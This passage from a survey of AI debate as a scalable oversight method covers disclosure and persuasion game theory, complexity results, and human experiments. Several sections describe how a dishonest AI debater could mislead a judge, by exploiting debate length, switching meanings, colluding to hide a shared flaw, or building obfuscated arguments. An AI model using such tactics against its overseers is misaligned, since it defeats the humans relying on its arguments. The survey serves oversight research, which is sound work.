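To reproduce this, Kovařík and Carey add pairs of features to a question, each with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. An undisclosed pair has no effect on the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater discloses the problem, the estimate falls to 0, and it recovers only when the honest debater discloses the fix. To make a question harder, its designer can add any number of pairs or make each fix consist of several features.

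This is consistent with the guarantee for N rounds, because every problem and every fix counts as a feature the answer depends on. But the necessary length then depends on how many distractions exist as well as on how complicated the original question was. A designer therefore can't determine how long the debate should be just from knowing that a claim takes six facts to establish.

### When each piece of evidence stands alone

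The failures above depend on facts interacting, meaning that one fact can cancel or reverse the meaning of another. Kovařík and Carey also consider evidence that doesn't interact. There, the question is whether some hidden fact is true, and the features are statistically independent once you know whether it is. An example is questionnaire answers from people who have never met.

Such evidence is easiest to measure in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds have log-odds of 0. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, positive if it supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. A piece that adds 2.0 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

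The available evidence then divides into items for the claim, items against it, and irrelevant facts. Each debater's best play is to disclose the strongest items for its own side. Nothing one debater discloses changes the value of the other's evidence, so the order of speaking doesn't matter. L equals H, and there is exactly one equilibrium answer.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three pieces of evidence support the claim, worth 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and three oppose it, worth 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

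| Rounds | Total for | Total against | Log-odds | Equilibrium verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | +0.1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.2 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

The correct answer, given all the evidence, is 0.33. After either one or two rounds of debate, the judge thinks the claim is probably true. Both debaters have played perfectly, and nobody benefits from speaking last. But neither verdict is stable in the sense used here, because the debater arguing against the claim could overturn it with evidence they already have.

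The error depends on how much evidence each debater has left to present. After two rounds, the supporting side has 0.5 log-odds of evidence left and the opposing side has 1.3, so the judge's log-odds are too high by 0.8. A short debate therefore favours a side with one or two very strong points over a side with many fairly good ones. It can be accurate if both sides have little evidence left or similar amounts.

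Kovařík and Carey show that a judge can sometimes estimate this during the debate, if the debaters disclose their strongest evidence first. Each item is then at least as strong as any later one from the same side. The judge can stop early once the losing side can no longer move the estimate past the midpoint between the two answers. In the example, a judge who has heard two of three rounds can't stop, because the last opposing item was worth 1.4 and another of that size would take the log-odds from +0.1 to −1.3.

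The same reasoning gives a limit on the final error if the judge knows how many relevant features exist. Suppose the debate ends after two rounds and the judge knows there are six features. The two undisclosed features can be worth at most 1.4 each, so the correct log-odds are within 2.8 of the judge's. This limit is very loose, since it allows any probability from 0.06 to 0.95. It also requires a rule about the order of disclosure, because in equilibrium a debater has no reason to present its best evidence first when the total is the same in any order.

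### Disclosing a fact a piece at a time

A statement often gives only part of a fact. For example, a witness may say which city somebody lives in without giving the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by letting each turn reveal one binary digit of a feature. The judge first learns which half of the range contains the feature's value, then which quarter, and so on.

The guarantee for this version assumes that changing the first feature moves the answer by at most C/2, the second by at most C/4, the third by at most C/8, and so on, for some constant C. Either debater can then go through the digits in order, starting with the first digit of feature 1, then the second digit of feature 1 and the first digit of feature 2, and so on. With each step, the worlds that still match what the judge has heard become more alike, and so do their answers.

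Kovařík and Carey state that the error after N rounds is at most C/2^√N, with √N rounded down. The last step of their proof appears to lose a factor of n, where n counts the completed passes through the pattern. The rest of the proof supports an error of at most C(n+2)/2^(n+1) after n(n+1)/2 rounds. After 10 rounds this bound is 0.19C, compared with 0.125C in the stated result. After 55 rounds it is 0.006C, slightly better than the stated result.

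Either way, the judge gets a good approximation long before the debaters have disclosed everything. This guarantee is much better than needing N rounds for N features, but it applies only when no minor detail can change the answer much. The lamp doesn't qualify, because its seventh switch matters as much as its first. A proof doesn't either, because one bad step anywhere makes it unsound. Debates about software or mathematics are probably more like these two cases than the ones the result covers.

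### A judge who draws conclusions from silence

The judge in feature debate is naive, and treats an undisclosed fact as if nobody had decided to leave it out. Economists usually study a more sceptical judge, who asks why an interested party revealed one fact and not another.

Suppose a seller has an inspection report rating a car from 1 to 10. The seller can show the report or withhold it, but can't forge one. If buyers treat silence as average, they value a car with no report at 5.5, so every seller with a 6 or above shows the report. Buyers then realise that silent sellers have cars rated 1 to 5, which average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 now want to show theirs too. This continues until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, traces this "unraveling" result to work by Paul Milgrom, Sanford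 Grossman and Oliver Hart around 1980.

This example does not need an opponent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the reader thinks strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the reader lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the reader's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

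With enough rounds, feature debate fits this last finding, since the debaters are completely opposed and even a naive judge reaches the truth. In a shorter debate they are just as opposed, but a naive judge can be badly wrong.

A sceptical judge can correct some of these errors. In the debate about the twenty-step proof, Bob would win at once by showing a bad step, so if he has seen all the steps and shows nothing, the judge can conclude that they are all sound. Alice doesn't need to disclose any steps, and Bob needs only one turn. The sceptical judge reaches the correct answer of 1, whereas the naive judge ended at 0.35.

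Scepticism can also help the judge decide whether the lamp is on if there are six rounds and Bob has the last word. Suppose Alice argues that the lamp is on and discloses six switches. If the seventh switch meant the lamp was off, Bob would disclose it. If Alice holds back more than one switch, the judge can treat that as a reason to doubt her.

The case in which Bob uses up Alice's turns is harder to fix. When Alice leaves an objection unanswered, the judge can't tell whether she has no answer or has run out of turns, and this ambiguity puts the honest debater at a disadvantage.

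### What a sceptical judge has to know

The judge has to know how likely Bob was to find a bad step in order to interpret his silence correctly. Suppose half of all proofs have a bad step, and Bob finds it 80% of the time. His silence should then raise the judge's confidence in the proof from 50% to 83%. A judge who believes Bob never misses a bad step would be certain the proof is correct whenever he is silent, and would be wrong one time in six.

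The judge also needs to know how much evidence each side is likely to hold. In the car example, suppose only half the sellers have a report. Silence is then a reasonable sign that no report exists, so buyers value a silent seller's car at about 4.6, and sellers with ratings from 1 to 4 can hide their reports. If buyers believe that 90% of sellers have a report, they value a silent seller's car at about 2.9, and only sellers with a 1 or 2 hide their reports.

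Rappoport proves a general version of this for the equilibrium that is best for the reader. A reader who comes to believe that a party holds more evidence will respond less favourably to anything that party discloses, whatever the reader's preferences. Here, "more evidence" means that whenever someone with one set of evidence could pass as someone with another by leaving things out, the reader thinks the first set is more likely, relative to the second, than before.

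Rappoport also cites research that found a similar effect in criminal juries. Jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they expected the prosecution to have more.

This is a serious difficulty for AI debate, which is meant for judges who don't know the file. A judge will punish honest debaters by expecting too much evidence, or let dishonest ones hide things by expecting too little. The debaters' search abilities also matter, and may change during training.

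Scepticism can even make a particular verdict worse. In the log-odds example, suppose the judge knows that each side has three items and discloses the strongest first, and expects each undisclosed item to be about half as strong as the weakest one that side has shown. After one round, the judge has seen 2.0 for the claim and 1.5 against, so it expects the supporting side to have stronger evidence left too. Its estimate is about 0.73, further from the correct 0.33 than the naive judge's 0.62. After two rounds, its estimate is about 0.48, which is closer than the naive judge's 0.52 and on the right side of even odds. The judge's reasoning is sensible in both cases, but the opposing side's items are unusually similar in strength.

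### Fixing a rule in advance

A judge who can't tell what silence means may still do better by announcing how they will decide. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who wants to side with the majority of five equally important points, each of which favours one party or the other. In one version, a single speaker can present two points that support their side. If any two such points persuade the listener, the listener decides wrongly in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, namely those where exactly two points favour the speaker.

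The listener can reduce this to four mistakes by numbering the points and accepting a pair only if both are from points 1 to 3, or both are from points 4 and 5. A speaker with three or more favourable points always has such a pair, while a speaker with only two usually doesn't. The rule works even though the numbering has nothing to do with the subject, because a speaker with fewer favourable points has fewer pairs to choose from.

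Heckett and Conitzer use the same idea for their two economists, who each submit four historical cases. One has 32 supporting cases to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which. Reading the submissions literally doesn't help the politician, because both economists can find four supporting cases. The politician can instead rank all possible sets of four cases at random, publish the ranking, and decide for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can make 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong one wins about 0.2% of the time.

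The politician doesn't need to know which cases exist, and neither economist needs to know which cases the other has. But the politician must be able to commit to the ranking and must be right that the better-supported side has more cases. Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Heckett and Conitzer show that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete.

Rules like this measure how much evidence each side has and ignore how strong it is. In the log-odds example, each side has three pieces of evidence, so ranking the pieces at random would do no better than tossing a coin.

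## One move or several when debaters disclose facts

In the pump case, an extra turn could correct a wrong verdict or overturn a correct one, because each debater could disclose only one document per turn. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) study the effect of taking turns when a speaker can disclose any amount of evidence in one turn. They use Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, except that the senders speak in a fixed order and each sees what the earlier ones have revealed.

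Li and Norman's real-world example is the lawsuit in which Students for Fair Admissions accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian-American applicants. Each side hired an economist, and the two economists analysed the same admissions data, reached very different conclusions, and rebutted each other's reports in turn.

### Working back from the last speaker

*Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu, 2018) solves the trial of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer when they speak in turn, with the prosecutor going first. The probability of guilt still starts at 0.3, but the judge now acquits when it is exactly 0.5. This gives the defence an exact best response, which it lacked when the judge convicted at 0.5.

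Backward induction starts with the defence. If the prosecutor leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.5 or below, the defence says nothing and wins. If the belief is higher, the defence does best by splitting it into 0.5 and 1. For example, a belief of 0.75 falls to 0.5 half the time, and the judge then acquits.

The prosecutor has to choose a test with this reply in mind. Suppose the test splits the starting belief of 0.3 into 0 and something higher:

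| Higher belief | How often the test produces it | Share of these the defence saves | Convictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Any doubt the prosecutor leaves helps the defence, so the prosecutor reveals the truth at once and the defence has nothing to add.

The outcome is the same if the defence goes first. A defence lawyer with no opponent would say nothing, because the judge already acquits at a 0.3 probability of guilt. But if a prosecutor speaks next, the defence does better to reveal the truth, which limits convictions to 30% of defendants. If the defence stays silent, the prosecutor can get 60% convicted.

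### What later speakers will leave alone

Li and Norman extend this reasoning to any number of senders. Each verdict has a region of beliefs in which the judge prefers it, and they first show that only the corners of these regions matter. In the trial, the corners are 0, 0.5 and 1. A sender loses nothing by splitting any other belief onto the corners of that belief's region, because the verdict either stays the same or, where the judge is indifferent, changes in that sender's favour.

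They then find the stable beliefs by working backwards from the last sender, who would leave some of the corner beliefs alone and split others further. The sender before it knows this, so it considers only the beliefs the last sender would leave alone, and drops any that it would rather split into others on the list. Each earlier sender does the same with the shortened list. In the trial, the defence leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 alone. The prosecutor never wins at 0.5 but would win half the time by splitting it into 0 and 1, so only 0 and 1 are stable.

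A stable belief is not quite the same as a stable verdict. A sender may dislike a stable belief and have the evidence to change it, but withhold that evidence because a later speaker's reply would leave the sender worse off.

The first sender has no reason to produce a belief that later senders will split, since it can choose the final result itself. Li and Norman prove that every equilibrium has the same outcome as a one-step equilibrium, in which only the first sender reveals anything. They construct the one-step equilibrium by combining everything the senders reveal in the original equilibrium and having the first sender reveal it all at the start. The later senders then add nothing, because they could have added the same information in the original equilibrium and chose not to.

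Wu independently reached a similar result, proving that there is always a silent equilibrium, meaning one in which at most one sender reveals anything.

In such a debate, the prosecutor would go back to leaving the judge in doubt if someone removed the defence. The defence says nothing in the trial, so a reader of the transcript could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is unnecessary.

### Opposed and partly shared interests

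Wu also shows that full revelation is always an equilibrium outcome when there are two senders and their payoffs add up to a constant. The second sender's payoff, plotted against the belief it inherits, is a concave closure, so the curve bends downwards. The first sender gets the rest of the constant, so its curve bends upwards, and a straight line between two points on it never falls below the curve. Splitting a belief therefore never hurts the first sender, so splitting it all the way into certainties is a best response.

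This leaves open whether there are other equilibria. Li and Norman show that every equilibrium is fully revealing if, at each corner belief that leaves some doubt, at least one sender would strictly prefer the judge to know the truth. When payoffs add up to a constant, one of two senders must have this preference unless both are indifferent. The condition doesn't depend on who speaks first, and it also works when the senders speak simultaneously.

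Without full opposition, the order can matter a lot. In one of Li and Norman's examples, there are two possible answers, and the judge starts with a belief of 0.8 in one of them. Sender 1 alone would split this into 0.5 and 1, so the judge would become certain 60% of the time. If sender 2 speaks afterwards, sender 2 would split a belief of 0.5 into 0 and 2/3, which sender 1 doesn't want, but would leave 2/3 alone. Sender 1 therefore splits 0.8 into 2/3 and 1, so the judge becomes certain only 40% of the time and learns less than from sender 1 alone.

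If sender 2 speaks first instead, the judge learns everything. Sender 1 can't commit to leaving a belief of 2/3 unchanged. It would split any uncertain belief in a way that gives sender 2 its lowest payoff, so sender 2 reveals the truth to avoid this.

This is compatible with Wu's result because both senders prefer leaving the judge at 2/3 to revealing the truth. They could not share that preference if one sender's gain were always the other's loss.

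Li and Norman prove that adding a sender who moves first can't make the outcome less informative, leaving aside exact ties in the senders' payoffs. The new sender's preferences come last in the backward calculation, so they can only remove beliefs from the stable list. The judge always learns at least as much as before when there are two possible answers, but with three or more, the judge may learn something different that is neither more nor less informative.

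Adding a sender anywhere else can help or hurt. This is a problem for AI debate, where an additional critic would naturally come after the debater it criticises. If the critic and the debater are fully opposed, the result about two opposed senders applies and this order does no harm. If they share some aims, adding the critic could make the first debater disclose less.

### Whether a second turn helps

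In Li and Norman's model, letting a sender speak more than once usually adds little, because only its last turn affects which beliefs are stable. If the speaking order is 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, the stable beliefs are the same as for 1, 3, 2. Sender 2 can reveal in its second turn anything it could have revealed in its first. Holding something back in the first turn to avoid provoking sender 3 doesn't help, because in equilibrium sender 3 already expects what sender 2 will reveal later.

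There is one exception, because whoever speaks first can choose among the stable beliefs. Suppose a machine failed because of its design, its manufacture or its installation, each equally likely. The stable beliefs are certainty about any one cause, an even split between design and manufacture, and an even split between manufacture and installation. These are the payoffs in Li and Norman's example:

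| Judge's belief | Sender 1 | Sender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of design | 0 | −1 |
| Certain of manufacture | −1 | −1 |
| Certain of installation | −1 | 0 |
| Design or manufacture | 0 | 1 |
| Manufacture or installation | 1 | 0 |

If sender 1 speaks first, it reveals only whether the design was at fault. Its average payoff is 2/3 and sender 2's is −1/3. If sender 2 speaks first, it reveals only whether the installation was at fault, and the payoffs are reversed. A sender therefore benefits from an additional opening turn, provided that it also keeps its later turn. The exception disappears when there are only two possible answers.

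Courts and debating societies allow many rounds of rebuttal, which seems strange if one turn each is enough. Li and Norman suggest that the reason is something they left out, such as limits on how much a speaker can convey in one argument, or information that only one side has. Extra turns mattered in the pump case because a speaker could convey only a limited amount in each argument.

### Speaking in turn or at the same time

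Li and Norman also find, again leaving aside exact ties, that no equilibrium of the game where debaters speak simultaneously is less informative than the equilibrium of the game where they speak in turn. With two possible answers, the simultaneous game is always at least as informative.

In the simultaneous game, a belief survives only if it is unimprovable for every sender. Some beliefs that don't meet this condition survive in the sequential game, because a sender may refrain from a split it likes if it expects a later speaker to split the result again.

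Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, give an example that shows how large the difference can be. There are five levels of disclosure, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). The judge learns the highest level that either sender discloses. The senders rank the levels like this, from best to worst:

- Sender 1: 2, 4, 1, 5, 3
- Sender 2: 1, 3, 2, 5, 4

When the senders speak at the same time, only level 5 is an equilibrium. At level 1, sender 1 would rather move to level 2. At level 2, sender 2 would rather move to level 3. At level 3, sender 1 would rather move to level 4. At level 4, sender 2 would rather disclose everything.

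Now suppose sender 1 speaks first and sender 2 second. Sender 1 would like level 2, but knows that sender 2 would then raise it to 3, which is sender 1's worst result. Sender 1 therefore discloses nothing. Sender 2 also discloses nothing because it prefers to stay at level 1, and the judge remains there. If sender 2 speaks first, the debate ends at level 2.

Giving sender 1 another turn doesn't help by itself, but it does help if the judge can commit to a rule for stopping. Suppose the judge hears sender 1, then sender 2, and then returns to sender 1 unless sender 2 has brought the disclosure to level 3. If sender 1 starts at level 3 or below, sender 2 will choose 3 and end the debate. Sender 1 prefers full disclosure to that outcome, so the threat of stopping makes it disclose everything in its first turn, leaving nothing to add in its second.

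These senders are only partly opposed, since both prefer levels 1 and 2 to full disclosure. If their rankings were fully opposed, one sender would prefer level 5 to any lower level and could bring it about on its turn, so no information would be lost by having them speak in order.

Li and Norman's comparison assumes that senders in the simultaneous game do not choose at random between tests, and that each can target its test at exactly the cases where another sender's test leaves doubt. Li and Norman point to examples in which one of these conditions fails and speaking in turn is more informative. Language models usually generate statements with some randomness, and two debaters who prepare separately may not be able to target their evidence so precisely. The comparison is therefore weak grounds for preferring simultaneous statements in AI debate.

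### Full disclosure that nobody wants

Another weakness of simultaneous disclosure is that full revelation can be an equilibrium even if every debater would prefer silence, as in the terrorist's trial. Suppose two debaters share a flaw, and each gets 1 if they both hide it and 0 if either discloses it. A debater never gets more by disclosing than by hiding, and gets less if the other hides.

Disclosing the flaw is weakly dominated, which means that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, argue that players are unlikely to use such strategies. They delete these strategies, then any that become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and repeat until no weakly dominated strategies remain. When the levels of disclosure form a single scale and nobody is indifferent between any two, the only outcome that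 survives is the senders' favourite equilibrium, which has the least disclosure. Full disclosure survives only if there is no other equilibrium.

Under the same conditions, having senders speak in turn can't improve on this outcome, but the judge can match it by choosing the order, going back to senders who have already spoken, and committing to stop. Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, reach similar conclusions about a manager who can carry out a project only if one of several experts supports it.

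Repeatedly deleting strategies assumes very rational players, as Hu and Sobel acknowledge, but training could have much the same effect without such reasoning. If a debater sometimes faces an opponent who hides the flaw, it would earn more by hiding the flaw too, and hiding it would never earn less.

How far this objection applies to AI debate depends on how opposed the debaters' interests are. In a zero-sum game between two debaters with the same facts, an equilibrium can leave out only facts that would make no difference to either of them, as in the pump case when both could submit the whole file. No equilibrium with less disclosure is better for both debaters, so the objection doesn't apply there, but it applies fully to anything that both want to hide.

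The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between simultaneous and sequential persuasion. Li and Norman (2019) note in *Sequential Persuasion*, an earlier draft of their paper, that this comparison covers the senders' favourite equilibria as well as the fully revealing ones.

### When the judge can hear only two facts

Speaking in turn has a very different effect when the judge has little time. Glazer and Rubinstein compare procedures in which the judge hears only two points. In their problem, described earlier, the judge fixes a rule in advance and wants to side with the debater favoured by most of the five points. Both debaters know all five, but each can present only points in their own favour. The problem would be trivial if the judge had time for three points, because the judge could ask one debater to present three favourable ones.

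These are the fewest mistakes that any rule can achieve, including the four already described for a single speaker:

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two points | 4 |
| Each debater presents one point, simultaneously | 5 |
| One debater presents a point, then the other replies with one | 3 |

The simultaneous procedure does worst because each debater often has to guess what the other will present. Under one of its best rules, the judge arranges the points in a circle, and the second debater wins by presenting a neighbour of the first debater's point. A first debater with three points in a row can safely present the middle one. But suppose the first debater has points 1, 2 and 4, and the second has 3 and 5. Point 5 beats point 1 but not point 2, and point 3 beats point 2 but not point 1. Each debater has to guess, and each wins half the time. This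 happens in ten of the 32 cases, so the judge makes five mistakes on average.

When the debaters speak in turn, the second one no longer has to guess. The best rule looks arbitrary at first:

| First debater presents | Replies that defeat it | Points the first debater needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

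The last column shows why it works. By presenting point 2, the first debater in effect claims to have points 2, 3 and 5. If this is false, the second debater has point 3 or point 5 and can show it. If the second debater presents anything else, the judge can infer that points 3 and 5 both favour the first debater, although nobody has presented either.

The rule gives the wrong result in three cases. The first debater wins when only points 1 and 2, or only points 3 and 4, support their side, and loses when only points 1, 3 and 5 do.

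Under this rule, the strength of a reply depends on the point it answers. The first debater wins if they present point 1 and the second replies with point 3, and also if they present point 3 and the second replies with point 1. So which of the two facts prevails depends on which was presented first. Order matters because the judge uses the reply to check a claim, rather than weighing the two facts against each other, and point 3 doesn't contradict the claim that somebody has points 1 and 2. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model is sequential and has this dependence on order.

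They also asked Tel Aviv University students which reply they would choose in a debate. In one question, an opponent has shown that education in Bangkok has got worse, and the student can show that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the closest city, and no other city got more than 21%. When the researchers replaced Bangkok with Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In another question, about which of two television channels is better, an opponent cites an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. Of 58 students, 69% chose to reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's.

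These students apparently felt that a good reply should be close to the argument it answers, even when closeness was irrelevant to the question. This fits the idea that replies vary in force, but it only weakly supports the theory. The researchers asked what the students would say, not what would persuade them as judges, and closeness does not determine which replies are effective in the table.

The apparent conflict between Glazer and Rubinstein's result and Li and Norman's comes from how much each model lets speakers reveal. Speakers in Li and Norman's model can reveal everything, so hearing the opponent first adds no options and may discourage disclosure. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, each speaker can present only one fact, and hearing the opponent first helps a speaker choose the fact that matters most. AI debates about large files are closer to this second case. However, the gain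 in Glazer and Rubinstein's example is small and depends on a carefully designed rule that the judge announces in advance.

### People playing the disclosure game

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested whether people reveal as much as the theory of opposed senders predicts. A computer picks one ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and the judge earns 50 for guessing its colour correctly. In one version, a single sender earns 100 if the judge guesses red, whatever the true colour. In the other, a second sender speaks after the first and earns money if the judge guesses blue.

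The senders can't see the ball. Each chooses one of three detectors, and the judge sees both the choice and the result:

- The full detector always reports the true colour.
- The partial detector sometimes errs in its sender's favour. The first sender's detector reports a blue ball as red 20% of the time and always reports a red ball correctly. The second sender's detector reports a red ball as blue 20% of the time and always reports a blue ball correctly.
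- The third option reports nothing.

A sender with no opponent should choose the partial detector, because it reports red 44% of the time and the full detector would do so only 30% of the time. The judge should still believe the partial detector's red reports, since a ball reported as red is red 68% of the time.

Adding an opponent reverses this advantage. If the first sender uses the partial detector and it reports red, the second sender should respond with its own partial detector. When the two reports conflict, the probability that the ball is red falls back to 30% and the judge should guess blue. The first sender then wins only 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the full detector, so it should choose the full detector.

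With one sender, people behaved much as predicted. Senders strongly preferred the partial detector, and judges followed its reports. With two senders, judges received significantly more information and earned more, but they got much less than full revelation. First senders used the partial detector less often than senders without an opponent did, but they still chose it more than any other option.

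Most of the additional information came from the second sender's own reports. The theory instead predicts that the first sender will reveal everything, leaving the second with nothing to add. Even so, if both biased senders use their partial detectors, a careful judge can guess correctly 94% of the time, compared with 86% with only one sender.

The first senders' choice was more reasonable than it looks. Second senders tended to reveal more when the first had been precise, but they often failed to choose the best reply, and judges sometimes ignored a good one. As a result, first senders earned about the same from the partial detector as from the full one. Wu and Ye also fitted a model in which players make mistakes, and in that model the partial detector is the first sender's most profitable choice.

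## One move or several when the question is too large to check

In the disclosure games, the judge lacks only facts. A judge can also have every fact but be unable to work out what they imply, like someone who has a list of a million numbers but doesn't know their total. Irving and colleagues studied debate for this kind of judge using complexity theory, which classifies questions by how much computation they take to answer. For such a judge, the number of moves makes a large difference.

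### Moves and complexity classes

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can do any amount of computation. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and the judge reads what they say and decides.

Without debaters, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P, which are the ones a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself.

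One statement from Alice extends this to NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Suppose a haulage company asks whether its 12 lorries can make 200 deliveries in a day. Finding a schedule may take an extremely long time, but once Alice shows one, the judge can check it quickly.

Now suppose the company asks whether some schedule would still work no matter which 20 of the region's 100 roads closed. There are more than 10^20 combinations, so the judge can't try them all. Alice shows a schedule, Bob names the 20 closures that would do the most damage, and the judge checks the schedule against those. Questions that two moves can settle in this way form the class Σ₂P. If Alice may also reroute the lorries after hearing which roads are closed, the debate has three moves and the class is Σ₃P.

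Logicians write such questions with the quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"). Alice's moves correspond to ∃, because she needs only one statement that works. Bob's correspond to ∀, because Alice's case must hold against every reply he could make. The rerouting question has the form ∃x ∀y ∃z, where x is the schedule, y is the set of closures and z is the new set of routes. Each further move adds a quantifier and raises the debate one level in the polynomial hierarchy of complexity theory.

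| Moves | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| 1 | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge | NP |
| 2 | Alice has a statement that no reply can defeat | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Alice has a statement and, for every reply, an answer that convinces the judge | Σ₃P |
| Polynomially many | Alice can win whatever Bob does | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for every question in PSPACE, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer with some polynomial-time judge. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

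Longer debates of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that an algorithm could solve the debate game by trying one line of play after another, using only enough memory to hold one transcript.

### Adding up a long list

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is what N numbers add up to. Alice could write out a running total for the judge to check line by line, which takes N − 1 additions.

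In a debate, Alice states the total of the whole list and of each half. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the total. Bob picks a half whose total he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. They stop when only two numbers are left, which the judge can add.

Take the list 14, 9, 22, 5, 31, 8, 17, 12. The total is 118, but Alice says it is 128.

| Round | Alice's disputed total | Halves she states | True halves | What happens next |
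|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 for all eight numbers | 50 and 78 | 50 and 68 | Bob picks the second half |
| 2 | 78 for the last four | 39 and 39 | 39 and 29 | Bob picks the second half |
| 3 | 39 for the last two | 17 and 12 | 17 and 12 | The judge adds them and gets 29 |

The judge makes three additions instead of seven. For a million numbers, the debate takes about 20 additions and the running total takes 999,999.

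If Alice's total is wrong and her two halves add up to it, at least one half is also wrong. If her total is right, she can state true halves every time, and Bob can't defeat her whichever half he picks.

Neither debater adds much evidence here. Alice's half-totals are bare claims because the judge can't check them yet. Bob discloses nothing, but he chooses which of her claims the debate pursues until it reaches something the judge can check. If he picks the first half in round 1, Alice wins with a false total, and the verdict isn't stable because Bob could overturn it by reopening the debate and picking the other half. Stopping early causes a similar problem, because after two rounds the judge would know only that 39 and 39 make 78.

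### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

In these debates, the side with the right answer has a strategy that wins against every opponent. Because the game is zero-sum, that side wins in every equilibrium. Unlike the persuasion results, this doesn't require the judge to have an accurate prior or be able to read the whole file.

The guarantee depends on matching the judge's procedure and the number of rounds to the question. Adding a turn to an arbitrary debate does not provide that guarantee. In the pump case, for example, one more document overturned a correct verdict.

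The honest debater may also need an impossible amount of computation. Irving and colleagues use the halving method to count prime numbers. For the primes below 10^60, it takes about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number at the end. But Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong, and the best known way to count these primes takes roughly 10^30 steps. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

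It also assumes that the debaters can state each claim exactly. Barnes and colleagues found that this was difficult in debates between people about physics problems. In a problem about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone or the ice and the air, depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so the liar must settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting itself. In theory, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

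However, Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of it, but also from giving the same answers as its own earlier copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates have no secret way to agree on a move and lose if their moves differ. If a team always plays rock, the other team can win with paper, but if teammates choose at random, they often fail to match.

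### An honest side with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) greatly reduces the computation an honest debater needs. It covers questions that somebody could settle with a written chain of T steps, some of which need human judgement. Its example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody has time to read every clause of every draft used in training. The debaters can predict what a person would say about a clause, but they may lie about it, so the judge's procedure consults real people.

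A basic version works much like the addition debate. Alice carries out the T steps and reports the state at the halfway point. Bob does the same computation, compares her report with his own record, and picks the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half he picked until they disagree about a single step, and a person judges that step.

The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, so winning the debate takes only somewhat more work than solving the problem. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because any lie must still differ somewhere from the honest debater's record. Another version covers human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next.

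The honest debater must still be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may need only a few steps to solve a problem, while an argument people could follow is too long for the system to produce. In that case, the debaters have to break the question up as they go, without ever writing out the full argument.

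### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Breaking up a question in this way lets a dishonest debater make an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often do this.

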